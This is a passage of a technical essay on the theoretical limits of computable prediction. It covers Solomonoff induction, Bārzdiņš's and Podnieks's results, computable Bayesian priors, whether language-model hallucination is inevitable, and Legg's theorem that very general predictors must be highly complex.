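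A mixture over all the measures that such programs compute would handle this sequence. But computing that mixture requires a stronger oracle, one that answers whether programs with access to the first oracle halt. Programs with the stronger oracle can construct a sequence that defeats the new mixture. Sterkenburg concludes that the two diagonal proofs work at every level of this hierarchy. Reflective oracles, invented later for environments containing other predictors, avoid the need for ever stronger oracles by answering some questions at random.

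Sterkenburg also considers how someone would use a predictor whose forecasts are only limit-computable. A forecaster has to answer before the next bit arrives, so someone must stop the approximation at some point and use its current value. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and fails on its own diagonal sequence. If no program could make that decision, the computable approximations don't make the method usable.

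### An ideal or an impossibility

Supporters of Solomonoff's theory accept that nobody can run the predictor, but they treat it as an ideal. Solomonoff called it a "gold standard" for induction, and Ming Li and Paul Vitányi suggest in their textbook that it may solve the philosophical problem of induction. A computable predictor can approximate it by limiting how many programs it tries and how long it runs each one. As these limits grow, its forecasts converge to those of the ideal predictor.

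Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this defence conflicts with the usual answer to another objection, that the forecasts depend on the choice of universal machine. In most programming languages, the shortest program for endless 0s is shorter than the one for ten 0s followed by endless 1s, but in some unusual languages it is longer. The usual answer is that the choice stops mattering as data accumulate. Any two universal machines can simulate each other, so each one's mixture gives every finite sequence at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability the other's gives it. When the data come from a computable source, the two mixtures' predictions therefore converge with probability 1.

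That answer fails for computable approximations. Each of them gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different ones. Suppose one forecaster treats every sequence as fair coin flips, and another gives probability 1/2 to "0s forever" and 1/2 to coin flips. If only 0s appear, the second forecaster becomes almost certain that 0s will continue forever, while the first still gives that outcome probability zero, no matter how many 0s appear. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that if one prior gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two priors' probabilities growing ever further apart on the same evidence. Neth considers requiring all approximations to rule out the same events, but then they would all ignore some of the same computable sequences, which defeats the original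 aim of ignoring none.

Sterkenburg goes further and doubts that the ideal gives any guidance. For any computable predictor, we can choose a universal machine and time limits so that the predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore excludes no computable predictor. Every such approximation also lacks the ideal's one distinctive merit, success on all computable sequences. And if we drop the requirement of computability, the mixture over all computable measures has the same merit, and its forecasts add up to 1, so we don't need semi-measures.

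The dispute has recently reached machine learning. In 2025, Chris Mingard and colleagues found that neural networks with randomly chosen parameters tend to compute simple functions, measuring simplicity with a standard data-compression algorithm. They suggested exploring a connection with Solomonoff's theory. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but sees little use in treating this preference as a stand-in for a universal one. Any computable learner must favour some patterns over others, and the practical task is to find out which patterns a given network favours and when they suit the data.

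The ideal can still serve as a benchmark in a proof, because its error bounds hold whether or not anyone can run it. But Sterkenburg's negative verdict seems right for methods that someone could use. Anyone building a computable mixture has to choose a list of hypotheses that a program can produce, though such lists can be very rich. Leshem's example is the list of predictors that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove to be total. A program can find them all by searching through proofs and can compute a mixture over them. The mixture is total too, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, because the predictor for the mixture's diagonal sequence would then be on the list. Stronger axioms may prove that the mixture is total and yield a longer list, but the mixture over that list has its own diagonal sequence.

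## How much a computable predictor can learn

A computable mixture learns every sequence on its list, so a longer list lets it learn more. Jānis Bārzdiņš proved in 1972 that no total predictor can improve on this approach. Some total predictor can learn every sequence in a *class*, meaning a set of computable sequences, exactly when one program can generate a list that contains the whole class. The program must return the j-th bit of the k-th sequence whenever it receives k and j.

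Suppose first that a total predictor p learns every sequence in the class. Any finite string can be extended forever by repeatedly adding the bit that p guesses next. Because p always makes a guess, each extension is computable, and a single program can list the extensions of all finite strings. As Belot explains, this list includes every sequence that p learns, because after p's last mistake the sequence continues as p guesses and is therefore the extension of its bits up to that point. For example, if p always guesses that the last bit will repeat, the list contains only sequences that eventually become constant.

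For the other half, suppose a program generates a list containing the class. The predictor alternates the entries of this list with those of a second list, which contains every finite string followed by 0s forever. It searches the combined list for the first sequence that matches the history and guesses that sequence's next bit. Every history matches one of the added sequences, so the search always ends and the predictor is total. As with the hypothetico-deductive method, it makes at most k − 1 mistakes if the true sequence is k-th in the combined list.

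Lenore and Manuel Blum remarked in 1975 that the learnable sequences are, in essence, those that programs can compute rapidly. "Rapidly" means within a single computable time limit for the whole class, though the limit may be enormous. One limit covers everything a total predictor learns, because a program can compute the longest time the predictor takes on any history of n bits. Conversely, the sequences computable within a given limit are learnable, because a program can go through all programs, stop each one when it exceeds the limit and write a 0 instead. Adding versions with every possible finite beginning covers the sequences whose programs exceed the limit only finitely often.

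### Podnieks's machine

The first half of the proof fails for a partial predictor, which may never produce the next guess needed to extend a string. In 1975 Kārlis Podnieks took advantage of this to build a partial predictor that weakly learns every computable sequence. No total predictor can do that, because each one gets every bit of its diagonal sequence wrong.

Podnieks's machine uses a numbered list of all programs. After n bits, it runs the programs with numbers up to log₂ n in parallel until one reproduces all n bits and outputs one more, which becomes the machine's prediction. If no program does this, the machine runs forever.

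Suppose that program N computes the sequence. Once n reaches 2ᴺ, program N is among the candidates and always passes, so the machine always answers. Before that point it can fail at most 2ᴺ times. Each wrong guess also eliminates the program that produced it, because that program no longer reproduces the data. By the n-th bit the machine has tried at most log₂ n programs, so it has made at most log₂ n wrong guesses. In the first n steps, the number of wrong or missing predictions is therefore at most

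2ᴺ + log₂ n,

and its share of n tends to zero. For N = 10, the machine fails at most 1,043 times in the first million steps.

This guarantee may take a very long time to become useful. If every bit string counts as a program and we number them in order of length, a 20-bit program has a number N above one million, and 2ᴺ has more than 300,000 digits. Trying programs only up to √n would lower the bound to N² + √n, but N would still roughly double with each extra bit of program length.

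The limit on the number of programs is essential. Without it, the search would always succeed, because some program writes the history followed by 0s. The machine would then be total and would have a diagonal sequence.

With the limit in place, the simple diagonal construction gets stuck forever, because at some point the machine gives no answer. If the machine always answered, the construction would produce a computable sequence on which every guess was wrong, contradicting the bound of log₂ n wrong guesses.

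To avoid waiting forever for an answer, an adversary can run the machine on all possible extensions of the current record in parallel until it answers on one of them. The adversary then writes that extension, followed by the opposite of the machine's guess, and starts again. Each search ends because the record followed by 0s forever is a computable sequence, and the machine answers on all but finitely many of its beginnings. The result is a computable sequence on which the machine makes infinitely many wrong guesses.

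The same strategy works against any partial predictor that might learn every computable sequence, so no partial predictor learns them all, as Podnieks had shown in 1974. But the strategy cannot force errors often, because Podnieks's machine makes at most log₂ n wrong guesses in n steps. Its hundredth wrong guess therefore cannot come before bit 2¹⁰⁰.

### Sequences that contain their own program's number

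Some partial predictors also learn classes that no total predictor can learn. A sequence is *self-describing* if, for some k, it begins with k 0s followed by a 1 and program k computes the whole sequence. Bārzdiņš used such sequences in 1971, and the Blums in 1975. A partial predictor can guess 0 until the first 1 appears, count the 0s, and then run program k to get each later bit. On a self-describing sequence it makes only one mistake, at the first 1. On other sequences program k may run forever, so the predictor is not total.

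Many such sequences exist, even though each program has to write out its own number. Stephen Kleene's *recursion theorem* shows that programs can do this. If one program computes a whole family of sequences S₁, S₂, S₃, ..., then by the theorem there is some number e for which program e computes Sₑ. Take any computable sequence and let Sₖ be the same sequence with its first k + 1 bits replaced by k 0s and a 1. Then Sₑ is self-describing and differs from the original in only finitely many places. Self-describing sequences can therefore be as complicated as any other computable sequences.

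Let p be a total predictor, and let Sₖ be the sequence that starts with k 0s and a 1, then continues with the opposite of p's guess at each step. For the number e that the theorem provides, Sₑ is self-describing, and p incorrectly predicts every bit after the first 1.

This construction fails against the partial predictor. Program e would run the predictor to find its next bit, the predictor would run program e to find that same bit, and so on without end. Program e would write nothing more, so it would not compute an infinite sequence.

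The partial predictor relies on each sequence containing the number of its own program, so it would fail on the same data if the programs were numbered differently. One might object that this is a coding trick. Belot replies that Podnieks's machine works without any such encoded number, so coding tricks cannot explain every advantage of partial predictors.

### Comparing successes and failures with a game

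*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) shows that every total predictor learns infinitely many computable sequences and fails on infinitely many others, and that every finite sequence can be continued into either kind. Both sets are countably infinite, so comparing their sizes does not show how much the predictor misses, but a game gives a finer comparison.

Given a class of computable sequences, two players can play a game in which they take turns adding one or more bits to a growing sequence. Player 1 wins if the infinite result belongs to the class, and Player 2 wins if it doesn't. The class is *effectively meagre* if some program can play as Player 2 and beat every opponent. Kurt Mehlhorn introduced the notion in 1973 with a different definition, which L. Lisagor later proved equivalent.

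A class is effectively meagre if a program can generate a list of sequences that includes all its members, because on turn k Player 2 can add a bit that differs from the k-th sequence at that place. The class of all computable sequences is not effectively meagre, because if a program plays for Player 2 and Player 1 adds a 0 on every turn, the resulting sequence is computable and Player 1 wins. The union of two effectively meagre classes is also effectively meagre, so a class of computable sequences and its complement within the computable sequences cannot both be effectively meagre.

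Lance Fortnow and colleagues proved in 1998 that the computable sequences that a total predictor learns form an effectively meagre class. Belot extended this in 2020 to much weaker kinds of success, such as beating chance. A predictor *beats chance* on a sequence if its error rate eventually stays below some fixed number less than one half. The computable sequences on which a total predictor does this also form an effectively meagre class. In the proof, Player 2 uses each turn to add the opposite of the predictor's guesses until the bits added on that turn make up more than two thirds of the sequence. If the sequence has 100 bits so far, 201 more are enough. The error rate therefore exceeds two thirds infinitely often, so the predictor does not beat chance.

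Fortnow and colleagues also showed that the class of self-describing sequences is not effectively meagre. Suppose a program plays for Player 2. Player 1 can open with k 0s and a 1, then add one 0 on every later turn. Each k leads to a computable sequence, and by the recursion theorem some k leads to a self-describing one, so Player 1 wins. A partial predictor can therefore learn a class on which no total predictor always beats chance. Letting a predictor give no answer on some histories matters more here than letting it make infinitely many errors.

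Another test counts a class as small if a program that bets on successive bits at even odds can make its winnings grow without limit on every sequence in the class. For example, if a total predictor errs 40% of the time, a gambler who always stakes a tenth of their money on its guess gains about 1.5% per bet in the long run. Some classes are small by this test but not effectively meagre, and for others the reverse is true. But Belot notes that total predictors face the same limit under both tests, and Fortnow and colleagues showed that the self-describing sequences are not small by the betting test either.

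### A dilemma for computable Bayesians

In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot asks how these limits affect Bayesian learners. A *computable prior* here is a computable probability measure that gives every finite string a positive probability.

If success means that the probability of the correct next bit converges to 1, a computable prior can succeed on a class exactly when some total predictor learns that class. Given such a predictor, Bārzdiņš's theorem provides a list of sequences, and a mixture over that list assigns the correct next bit a probability that converges to 1 on each of them.

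The converse requires turning the prior's forecasts into a predictor that always produces a guess. Comparing a forecast with 1/2 may never finish, so Belot instead constructs a threshold between 1/2 and 1 that no forecast equals. He chooses its digits one by one so that it differs from the forecast on each history in turn. A predictor that guesses 0 when the probability of 0 is above this threshold, and 1 when it is below, always produces a guess. If the prior comes to assign probabilities near 1 to the correct bits, its forecasts end up on the correct side of the threshold.

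The prior still succeeds only on an effectively meagre class even if its predictions are allowed to be uncertain at a fixed set of steps that makes up less than half of the total.

A weaker requirement is that the probability of the correct bit eventually stays above one half. A computable prior can then match any partial predictor. It forecasts exactly one half while the predictor's program is still running. If the program outputs a bit after k steps, the prior gives that bit probability 1/2 + 1/10ᵏ⁺¹, so a bit output after five steps gets 0.500001. We can compute this forecast to any precision by running the program long enough. In this sense, some computable prior learns every self-describing sequence, and another weakly learns every computable sequence.

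To cover this wider range, a prior must make some forecasts with low confidence. Suppose a prior learns a class, and its forecasts on each sequence in the class come within some fixed distance of one half only finitely often. A threshold within that distance of one half would then turn the forecasts into a total predictor that learns the class. So if no program can generate a list containing the class, then however small the distance, the forecasts on some sequence in the class come that close to one half infinitely often. The prior just described never moves more than 0.01 from one half. Its log loss is therefore at least 0.97 bits per step, at best slightly better than the 1 bit per step of a forecaster that treats the data as coin flips.

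A computable prior that learns every self-describing sequence also cannot be certain that the data are computable, even when this is known. A prior with that certainty divides all its probability among individual computable sequences. It gives every finite string positive probability, so each string begins at least one of these sequences, and on that sequence the prior's forecasts eventually favour the correct bit. Player 2 can therefore always find, by searching, an extension on which the forecast differs from one half, add it, and then add the less likely bit. The prior thus learns only an effectively meagre class, which cannot include every self-describing sequence. Belot leaves open whether a computable prior that is certain the data are computable could weakly learn every computable sequence, but conjectures that none can.

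This is a serious problem for Bayesians who want a prior to express what they know, because including a true belief about the data limits what they can learn. It matters less to someone who only wants correct guesses and is willing to ignore the probabilities.

### Must language models hallucinate?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, applied these arguments to large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. In ordinary usage, a model *hallucinates* when it produces a plausible falsehood. To define the term formally, Xu and colleagues treat a model as a total computable function from prompts to answers and assume a *ground truth*, a function that gives the one correct answer to each prompt. The model hallucinates if, however many correct examples it trains on, it still answers some prompt incorrectly.

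Xu and colleagues number all the prompts and all the states that the models on a given list can reach in training. They define the correct answer to the i-th prompt as a string that none of the first i states outputs for it. This ground truth is computable, and the k-th state gets every prompt from the k-th onward wrong. The same reasoning applies to any single model. They also prove a version of Bārzdiņš's theorem for language models. The ground truths that any given model can learn perfectly all lie in a list that one program can generate, and for any such list, some model can learn every ground truth on it.

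Xu and colleagues' theorem is correct, but it does not justify their conclusion that hallucination is unavoidable in real models. Their proof works by defining the correct answers to contradict the models' outputs. People's birthdays do not depend on what a model outputs, and a finite table could store them all. The experiments do not test the theorem either. In one, they asked models available in early 2024 to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. All of the models failed at length seven, where the answer has 128 strings. A few lines of code can produce this list, so the failures came from weaknesses in those models, not from a limit on computation.

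Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but prove that errors can still be rare. Suppose that prompts and training examples come at random from the same fixed distribution, and that the examples have correct answers. Then for any ground truth, even an uncomputable one, enough examples make the probability of a wrong answer as small as we like. The predictor may still fail on infinitely many prompts, because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. For example, if each whole number i from 1 upward has probability 1/2ⁱ, all the numbers above 20 together have a probability of less than one in a million.

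Their proof uses a program that memorises its training examples and returns an empty answer to every other prompt. Prompts above some length have very little total probability, and a large enough sample covers nearly all the probability of the shorter ones. But there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters made from the English letters and a space, so the sample may have to be impractically large. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this and show that, without further assumptions about language, no method can do much better in the worst case. Their result answers the argument from computability, but it gives no reason to expect real models to become reliable.

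The relevant measure of failure depends on how the inputs arise. If a model fails infinitely often, correcting finitely many answers will never make it perfect. If its probability of failure is small, users will rarely see an error as long as their prompts keep coming from the same distribution. Effective meagreness matters when an opponent controls part of the input, because it means the opponent can always steer away from success. It does not measure how often failures occur when nobody is trying to cause them.

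*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains everyday errors statistically. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the analysis predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to correct this because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's score. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be useless.

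Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, asks how many questions a program can answer correctly if it is allowed to abstain. A diagonal argument shows that no total program F can answer "yes" for every program that prints 1 when given its own number and "no" for every program that prints 0, even if F can answer or abstain as it likes on the rest. If F existed, we could write a program that runs F on its input and prints 0 if F answers "yes" and 1 otherwise. Given its own number, this program would print 0 if F answers "yes" and 1 if F answers "no" or abstains, so F fails on it in every case.

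Imamura applies the same kind of limit to mathematics. In a consistent formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, no total program can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the others. A partial program can do this by searching for a proof and a refutation at the same time, but it runs forever if the sentence has neither.

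## Legg's theorem: powerful predictors must be complex

Every total predictor fails on some computable sequences, but this might not matter much if those sequences were all very complicated. Legg therefore asked whether a short program could learn every *simple* computable sequence, meaning every one with Kolmogorov complexity at most some number n. He put no limit on the time, memory or data the program could use. Solomonoff's predictor has a short definition but is not computable, and Legg wanted to know whether a computable predictor could be nearly as general and just as "elegant".

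For any n, some total predictor learns every infinite sequence written by a program of at most n bits. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ such programs, so a predictor could store those that write infinite sequences and use the first whose output matches the history. This predictor might be as long as all the stored programs combined, and the open question was how much shorter it could be.

### The lower bound

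Suppose that a total predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and let K(p) be the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as p. Since p gets every bit of its own diagonal sequence wrong, that sequence must have complexity above n. But its complexity is at most K(p) + c, where c is the length of the fixed wrapper that flips p's guesses, so K(p) must be greater than n − c. If the wrapper has 500 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million bits must have a complexity of more than 999,500 bits. Similarly, a predictor with a complexity of 2,000 bits fails to learn some sequence of complexity at most 2,500 bits, whatever its design or running time.

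Legg notes that the statistician Philip Dawid made a related remark in 1985. Dawid observed that a forecasting system for a whole family of probability distributions must be more complex than one for a single member of the family, but did not say how to measure complexity.

### A predictor that stores one number

Legg also shows that the lower bound is nearly exact. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that write infinite sequences. His predictor has h built in, and on a history of k bits it takes these steps:

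1. Run all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have each written k + 1 bits.
2. Among those h programs, find the first, in a fixed order, whose output begins with the history.
3. Guess the next bit of that program's output, or 0 if no output matches.

Step 1 always finishes because h programs write forever, so the predictor is total. Suppose there are only seven programs. Three write forever, and the other four stop after at most 40 bits. On a history of ten bits, the first three programs to write 11 bits may include one that will later stop, and may leave out the one that generates the data. But once the history has 40 bits, only the three programs that write forever can write 41 bits, so the predictor finds exactly those three. Each wrong guess from then on eliminates a program, so the predictor makes at most two more mistakes.

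Since h is less than 2ⁿ⁺¹, it takes at most n + 1 bits to write down, plus about 2 log₂(n + 1) bits to mark where the number ends. For n = 1,000 the total is about 1,021 bits, and the length of the rest of the program doesn't depend on n. The shortest predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n therefore has a complexity of n, give or take a constant and a logarithmic term.

Storing a count takes far less space than storing a table of which programs write forever. For n = 20, the table takes about two million bits, one per program, while the count takes at most 21. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes a similar saving using the *halting probability*, the probability that a universal machine halts when coin flips supply its program. The first n bits of this number are enough to decide whether any given program of at most n bits halts. To do so, we run all programs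 in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that have halted, until the sum reaches the value given by the known bits. A program of at most n bits that is still running at that point will never halt, because if it halted, its probability would push the sum above the true value.

No program can compute h from n. If one did, we could replace the stored number with that program and a description of n. When n is one million, for example, its description takes fewer than 30 bits, and everything else in the predictor would have a fixed length. For large enough n, the predictor's complexity would then be far below n, which contradicts the lower bound.

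Guessing h does not help either. If the guess is too high, the predictor waits forever on long histories, while if it is too low, the predictor always answers but may never wait long enough for a slow program that generates the data. So we know that a suitable predictor exists for every n, and we know its whole program except for one number, which we have no general way to find.

### Complex sequences can be easy to learn

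Despite the lower bound, a predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. Legg gives a simple example. Take a string of a million random bits and continue it with 0s forever. The sequence almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because any program for it also outputs the random string as its first million bits. Yet the predictor that always guesses 0 learns the sequence, since it makes no mistakes after the first million bits.

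In this example all the complexity lies in the beginning of the sequence. If the block of a million random bits repeats forever instead, what remains is about as complex however much we remove from the start, but a short predictor still learns the sequence. It tries every pattern made of a beginning and a repeating block, from the shortest upward, and guesses that the first one that fits the history will continue. Another short predictor learns every primitive recursive sequence, including ones of arbitrarily high complexity, because a program can list them all.

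A short predictor can therefore learn infinitely many sequences far more complex than itself. The lower bound implies only that it fails on at least one sequence slightly more complex than itself.

### Single sequences that need a complex predictor

Legg proves that for every n, there is a computable sequence of complexity about n that no total predictor shorter than n bits learns. So a predictor may need to be long to learn even one sequence, not just to learn all simple sequences.

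The proof uses a *meta-predictor*, which bases its guesses on other predictors' records. It has N, the number of total predictors shorter than n bits, built in. On a history of k bits, it runs every program shorter than n bits on every string of up to k bits, until N programs have answered on all of them. It then counts how many bits of the history each of these N candidates would have guessed wrongly and copies the guess of the candidate with the fewest errors, breaking ties by a fixed order.

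At first the candidates may include programs that are not total, but each of these runs forever on some string. Once the history is longer than all those strings, only the total predictors qualify. The meta-predictor is itself total because N programs always answer, so it has a diagonal sequence.

The meta-predictor guesses wrong at every step of that sequence, so the candidate it copies is also wrong at every step. Suppose there are three total predictors shorter than n bits, and one of them makes only five errors on the whole sequence. After the candidates have settled, the one with the fewest errors never has more than five. Each time the meta-predictor copies a candidate, that candidate's error count goes up by one, so it can copy each of the three at most six times, or 18 times in total. But the sequence is infinite, so all three predictors must make infinitely many errors. The same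 reasoning works for any number of predictors.

Since N is less than 2ⁿ, the complexity of the meta-predictor and of its diagonal sequence is at most about n plus a logarithmic term. The table below compares this sequence, for n = 1,000,000, with two easier ones.

| Sequence | Complexity | Shortest predictor that learns it |
|---|---|---|
| 010101… | small | small |
| A random block of a million bits, repeated forever | about a million bits | small |
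| Diagonal sequence of the meta-predictor | about a million bits | about a million bits |

A predictor for the repeating block can read the block from the data, but Legg points out that a predictor for the diagonal sequence needs information it cannot get from the sequence, however much of it it sees. He also proves that such sequences take extremely long to compute, which matters when computing time is limited.

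### No proof for any particular program

The lower bound leads to a limit on what can be proved. A *formal system* here is a set of axioms and rules from which a program can generate all the theorems one by one. According to Legg's theorem, every such system has a threshold m. For any n greater than m, infinitely many programs learn every sequence of complexity up to n, but the system cannot prove that any particular program does.

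The proof uses a program that, for a fixed n, searches through all the system's proofs. When it finds a proof that some program p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, it outputs p and stops. The search program contains a description of the formal system, code for generating proofs, and the number n. Only the last part gets longer as n grows, roughly like log₂ n. If the search succeeds, the search program is itself a description of p, so K(p) is at most a constant plus about log₂ n. But if p really learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then K(p) is greater than n − c. These two bounds contradict each other for large n, so the search never succeeds.

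This argument is modeled on a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Chaitin (1974) measured what a formal system can prove by the number of bits in its axioms. He showed that each system has a threshold such that it cannot prove, of any specific string, that the string's complexity is higher. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, proves the theorem with the same kind of search. If the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large thresholds, a short program could search for one and print the string it describes. That string would then have high complexity even though a short program prints it, which is a contradiction.

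Shen compares this to the Berry paradox, in which a short phrase seems to define the smallest number that no short phrase defines. The theorem also means that truths we can be practically certain of may have no proof. If we toss a coin a million times, the resulting string almost certainly has a complexity far above the threshold, but the system cannot prove it.

### Consistency and truth

Legg states his theorem for any consistent system that can express statements about which programs learn which sequences. His proof, however, also assumes that if the search finds a proof that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, then p really does. Consistency does not guarantee this, because a consistent system can prove false statements as long as it does not also prove their negations. For example, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Peano arithmetic remains consistent when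 we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If the search stopped at a false statement about a weak program, the lower bound would not apply to that program and there would be no contradiction.

The theorem is false if we read its conditions literally. A trivial counterexample is a system whose axioms are all the statements of the form "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n", for every program p and every number n, with no axioms about what programs do. The system is consistent because nothing in it contradicts these axioms, and it proves every statement of this form, true or false.

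Chaitin's theorem does not have this problem if the system includes some basic arithmetic. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (Salehi and Seraji, 2016) shows that consistency is then enough. Suppose the system proved that a string has complexity above m when some program of at most m bits in fact produces it. Running that program is a finite calculation, which the system can reproduce as a proof, so the system would also prove that the complexity is not above m, a contradiction. The same method does not work directly for Legg's statements, because whether a predictor learns a sequence depends on infinitely many guesses, and no finite calculation can show that it fails.

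But a system with enough arithmetic can derive the contradiction using the diagonal construction. Suppose it proves that p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, where p is the program that the search outputs. The system can also prove that the search outputs p, since this is a finite calculation. The statement that p learns these sequences includes the claim that p answers on every history. From this the system can prove, by induction on the number of bits, that the diagonal procedure for p writes an infinite sequence and that p gets every bit of it wrong.

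The search program and the wrapper together form a program for this sequence, which is shorter than n bits when n is large. The system can verify this by counting, so it proves that the sequence has complexity at most n. This and the original statement together imply that p learns the sequence. The system has now proved both that p eventually stops making mistakes on the sequence and that it never does, so the system is inconsistent.

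Legg's theorem therefore holds for every consistent system that includes Peano arithmetic, and in a slightly stronger form than he gives. Above the threshold, such a system proves no statement of this kind, whether true or false. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) repeats the original proof without the extra condition, but the omission matters only for systems too weak to reason about programs.

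### How high the threshold is

Legg estimates that the threshold is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language, but he does not show a calculation. In the proof, describing n takes only about 18 bits when n is near 1,000, so almost all of the threshold comes from the axioms, the code that searches for proofs and the wrapper that flips guesses. For the estimate to be right, these fixed parts must fit into about 980 bits, or roughly 120 characters of ordinary text.

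Calculations for the older theorem make that look optimistic. Chaitin, in *The Limits of Mathematics*, states that a formal system of N bits cannot exhibit a specific object of complexity greater than N + c. Using versions of the programming language LISP, he obtained values for c of 2,359, 1,127, 994 and 735 bits in four papers. Shen more cautiously says that for most natural choices the threshold in Chaitin's theorem does not exceed 100,000 bits.

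No single figure is correct for all programming languages. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) discusses an objection by the philosopher Panu Raatikainen, who showed that for any theory we can choose the universal machine so that Chaitin's threshold is zero. The reply is that such machines are very unnatural. Raatikainen's point counts against treating the threshold as a measure of how much a theory can prove. It does not affect Legg's main claim, because every choice of machine gives some finite threshold, and even 100,000 bits is only 12.5 kilobytes, much smaller than many everyday programs.

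### Mathematics, experiment and search

Legg concludes from these results that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour", because complex predictors will be hard to analyse and, beyond the threshold, impossible to analyse.

The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because a program can be very complex in this sense and still be easy to understand. A complexity of 1,000 bits is only 125 bytes. For n equal to one billion, the predictor that stores h has about a billion bits, but nearly all of them belong to a single number that we can't compute. The method itself is simple, and a proof of a few paragraphs shows that it works for every n if the number is right.

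The second reason is sound, but it applies only to proofs about particular programs. Peano arithmetic can prove that a suitable predictor exists for every n. For n = 1,000, it can even prove that at least one program on a specific list is suitable. The list contains the about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs made by putting each possible value of h into the predictor. But if n is above the threshold, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that any specific program on the list is suitable.

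We cannot identify the right program by experiment either. Whether a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n depends on how it behaves on infinitely long sequences, and one that has made no mistakes for a billion bits may still make infinitely many later. Experiments can measure how well a predictor works on the kinds of data we test it on. This is often what we want to know, but it is a much weaker claim than the one the theorem shows we cannot prove.

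Legg and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly, writing that there is "no hope for a general learning algorithm" that is computable and can learn any computable data. This is correct if "general" means all computable data. But the first half of their paper gives guarantees for Bayesian learners when the true source is on their list of hypotheses. Suppose the true source has prior weight w, and error is measured by squared differences between the square roots of the true and forecast probabilities. If the learner predicts with a weighted mixture of its hypotheses, its expected total error is at most ln(1/w). If it always predicts with its single most probable hypothesis, the bound is 21/w. For a weight of 1/1024, these bounds are about 6.9 and 21,504, although the paper notes that the second method often does much better than its bound. A computable learner with a well-chosen list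 can therefore be very useful without being general in their sense.

Legg mentions two existing methods that learn some complex sequences and miss others, the Lempel–Ziv algorithm and context tree weighting. Both are data-compression techniques that can also make predictions. His theorem assumes that the predictor is total and that it eventually stops making mistakes. Podnieks's machine meets neither condition, and it weakly learns every computable sequence despite being short.

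Legg extends his results to reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses actions to maximize its reward. The extension is simple if the environment shows the agent a sequence bit by bit and rewards it for predicting each next bit correctly. A computable agent's choices then define a total predictor. If the agent eventually earns every reward on each sequence of complexity up to n, its own complexity must be at least about n. But an agent can do well in the environments people care about without learning to predict all of these sequences.

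It is less clear whether search or training could produce a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The lower bound rules out a program that takes only n as input and outputs such a predictor for every n, because the program and n together would be too short a description of the predictor. A training procedure also receives data and may make random choices, both of which can add to the complexity of the result. A gigabyte of data contains eight billion bits, so the required length alone is not an obstacle.

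But the extra bits must also be the right ones. A random guess at h for n = 1,000 has about a one in 2 × 10³⁰¹ chance of being correct. In *Forbidden Information*, Levin gives a reason to doubt that other sources would do much better. He proves that any extension of Peano arithmetic that settles every n-bit statement contains nearly all the information in the first n bits of any number that a program can approximate from below, such as the halting probability. He also argues that nobody can create significant information about a specific mathematical sequence. If very general predictors need information of this kind, training on ordinary data is unlikely to supply it. Legg's theorem does not settle whether they do, because it shows only how long such predictors must be.

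## What changes when computing time is limited

The predictor that stores h needs that number because it cannot tell how long to wait for slow programs. If every sequence has to meet a known deadline, the number is unnecessary. Legg shows that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program writes the first n bits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all n from some point on. On a history of n bits, the predictor takes these steps:

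1. Run every program of at most n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps.
2. Keep those that have written at least n + 1 bits, the first n of which match the history.
3. Guess the next bit of the shortest program kept, breaking ties by a fixed order, or guess 1 if there is none.

Suppose a program of ℓ bits writes the sequence on time. Once the history is long enough, this program always passes step 2. Fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) programs come before it in the order, and each wrong guess from then on eliminates one of them, so the mistakes eventually stop.

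The predictor's program has a fixed length, however complex the sequence is. Legg adds that any faster-growing computable time limit would also work, which is why sequences that require a complex predictor are so slow to compute.

The predictor is also very slow. It runs almost 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, or about 2²ⁿ⁺² steps per guess. For n = 20 this is 2⁴², or 4.4 trillion steps, which take about 73 minutes at a billion steps per second. For n = 40, one guess takes about 150 million years at the same speed.

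This predictor is total, so it has a diagonal sequence. The usual procedure runs the predictor for about 2⁴² steps to find bit 21, which was due within 2²¹ steps, or about two million. Every program for the sequence must miss the deadline infinitely often, because if one met it from some point on, the predictor would learn the sequence, and it gets every bit wrong. The diagonal sequence therefore doesn't contradict the predictor's success on sequences that can be computed in time.

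### Hibbard's objection

In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard argues that this short predictor is universal for practical purposes. He cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations. Since 2ⁿ is larger than this for n above 400, any sequence a physical process could generate meets the deadline for those n. Hibbard concludes that an elegant universal predictor exists for the physical world, although he concedes that it needs too much computing time to run there.

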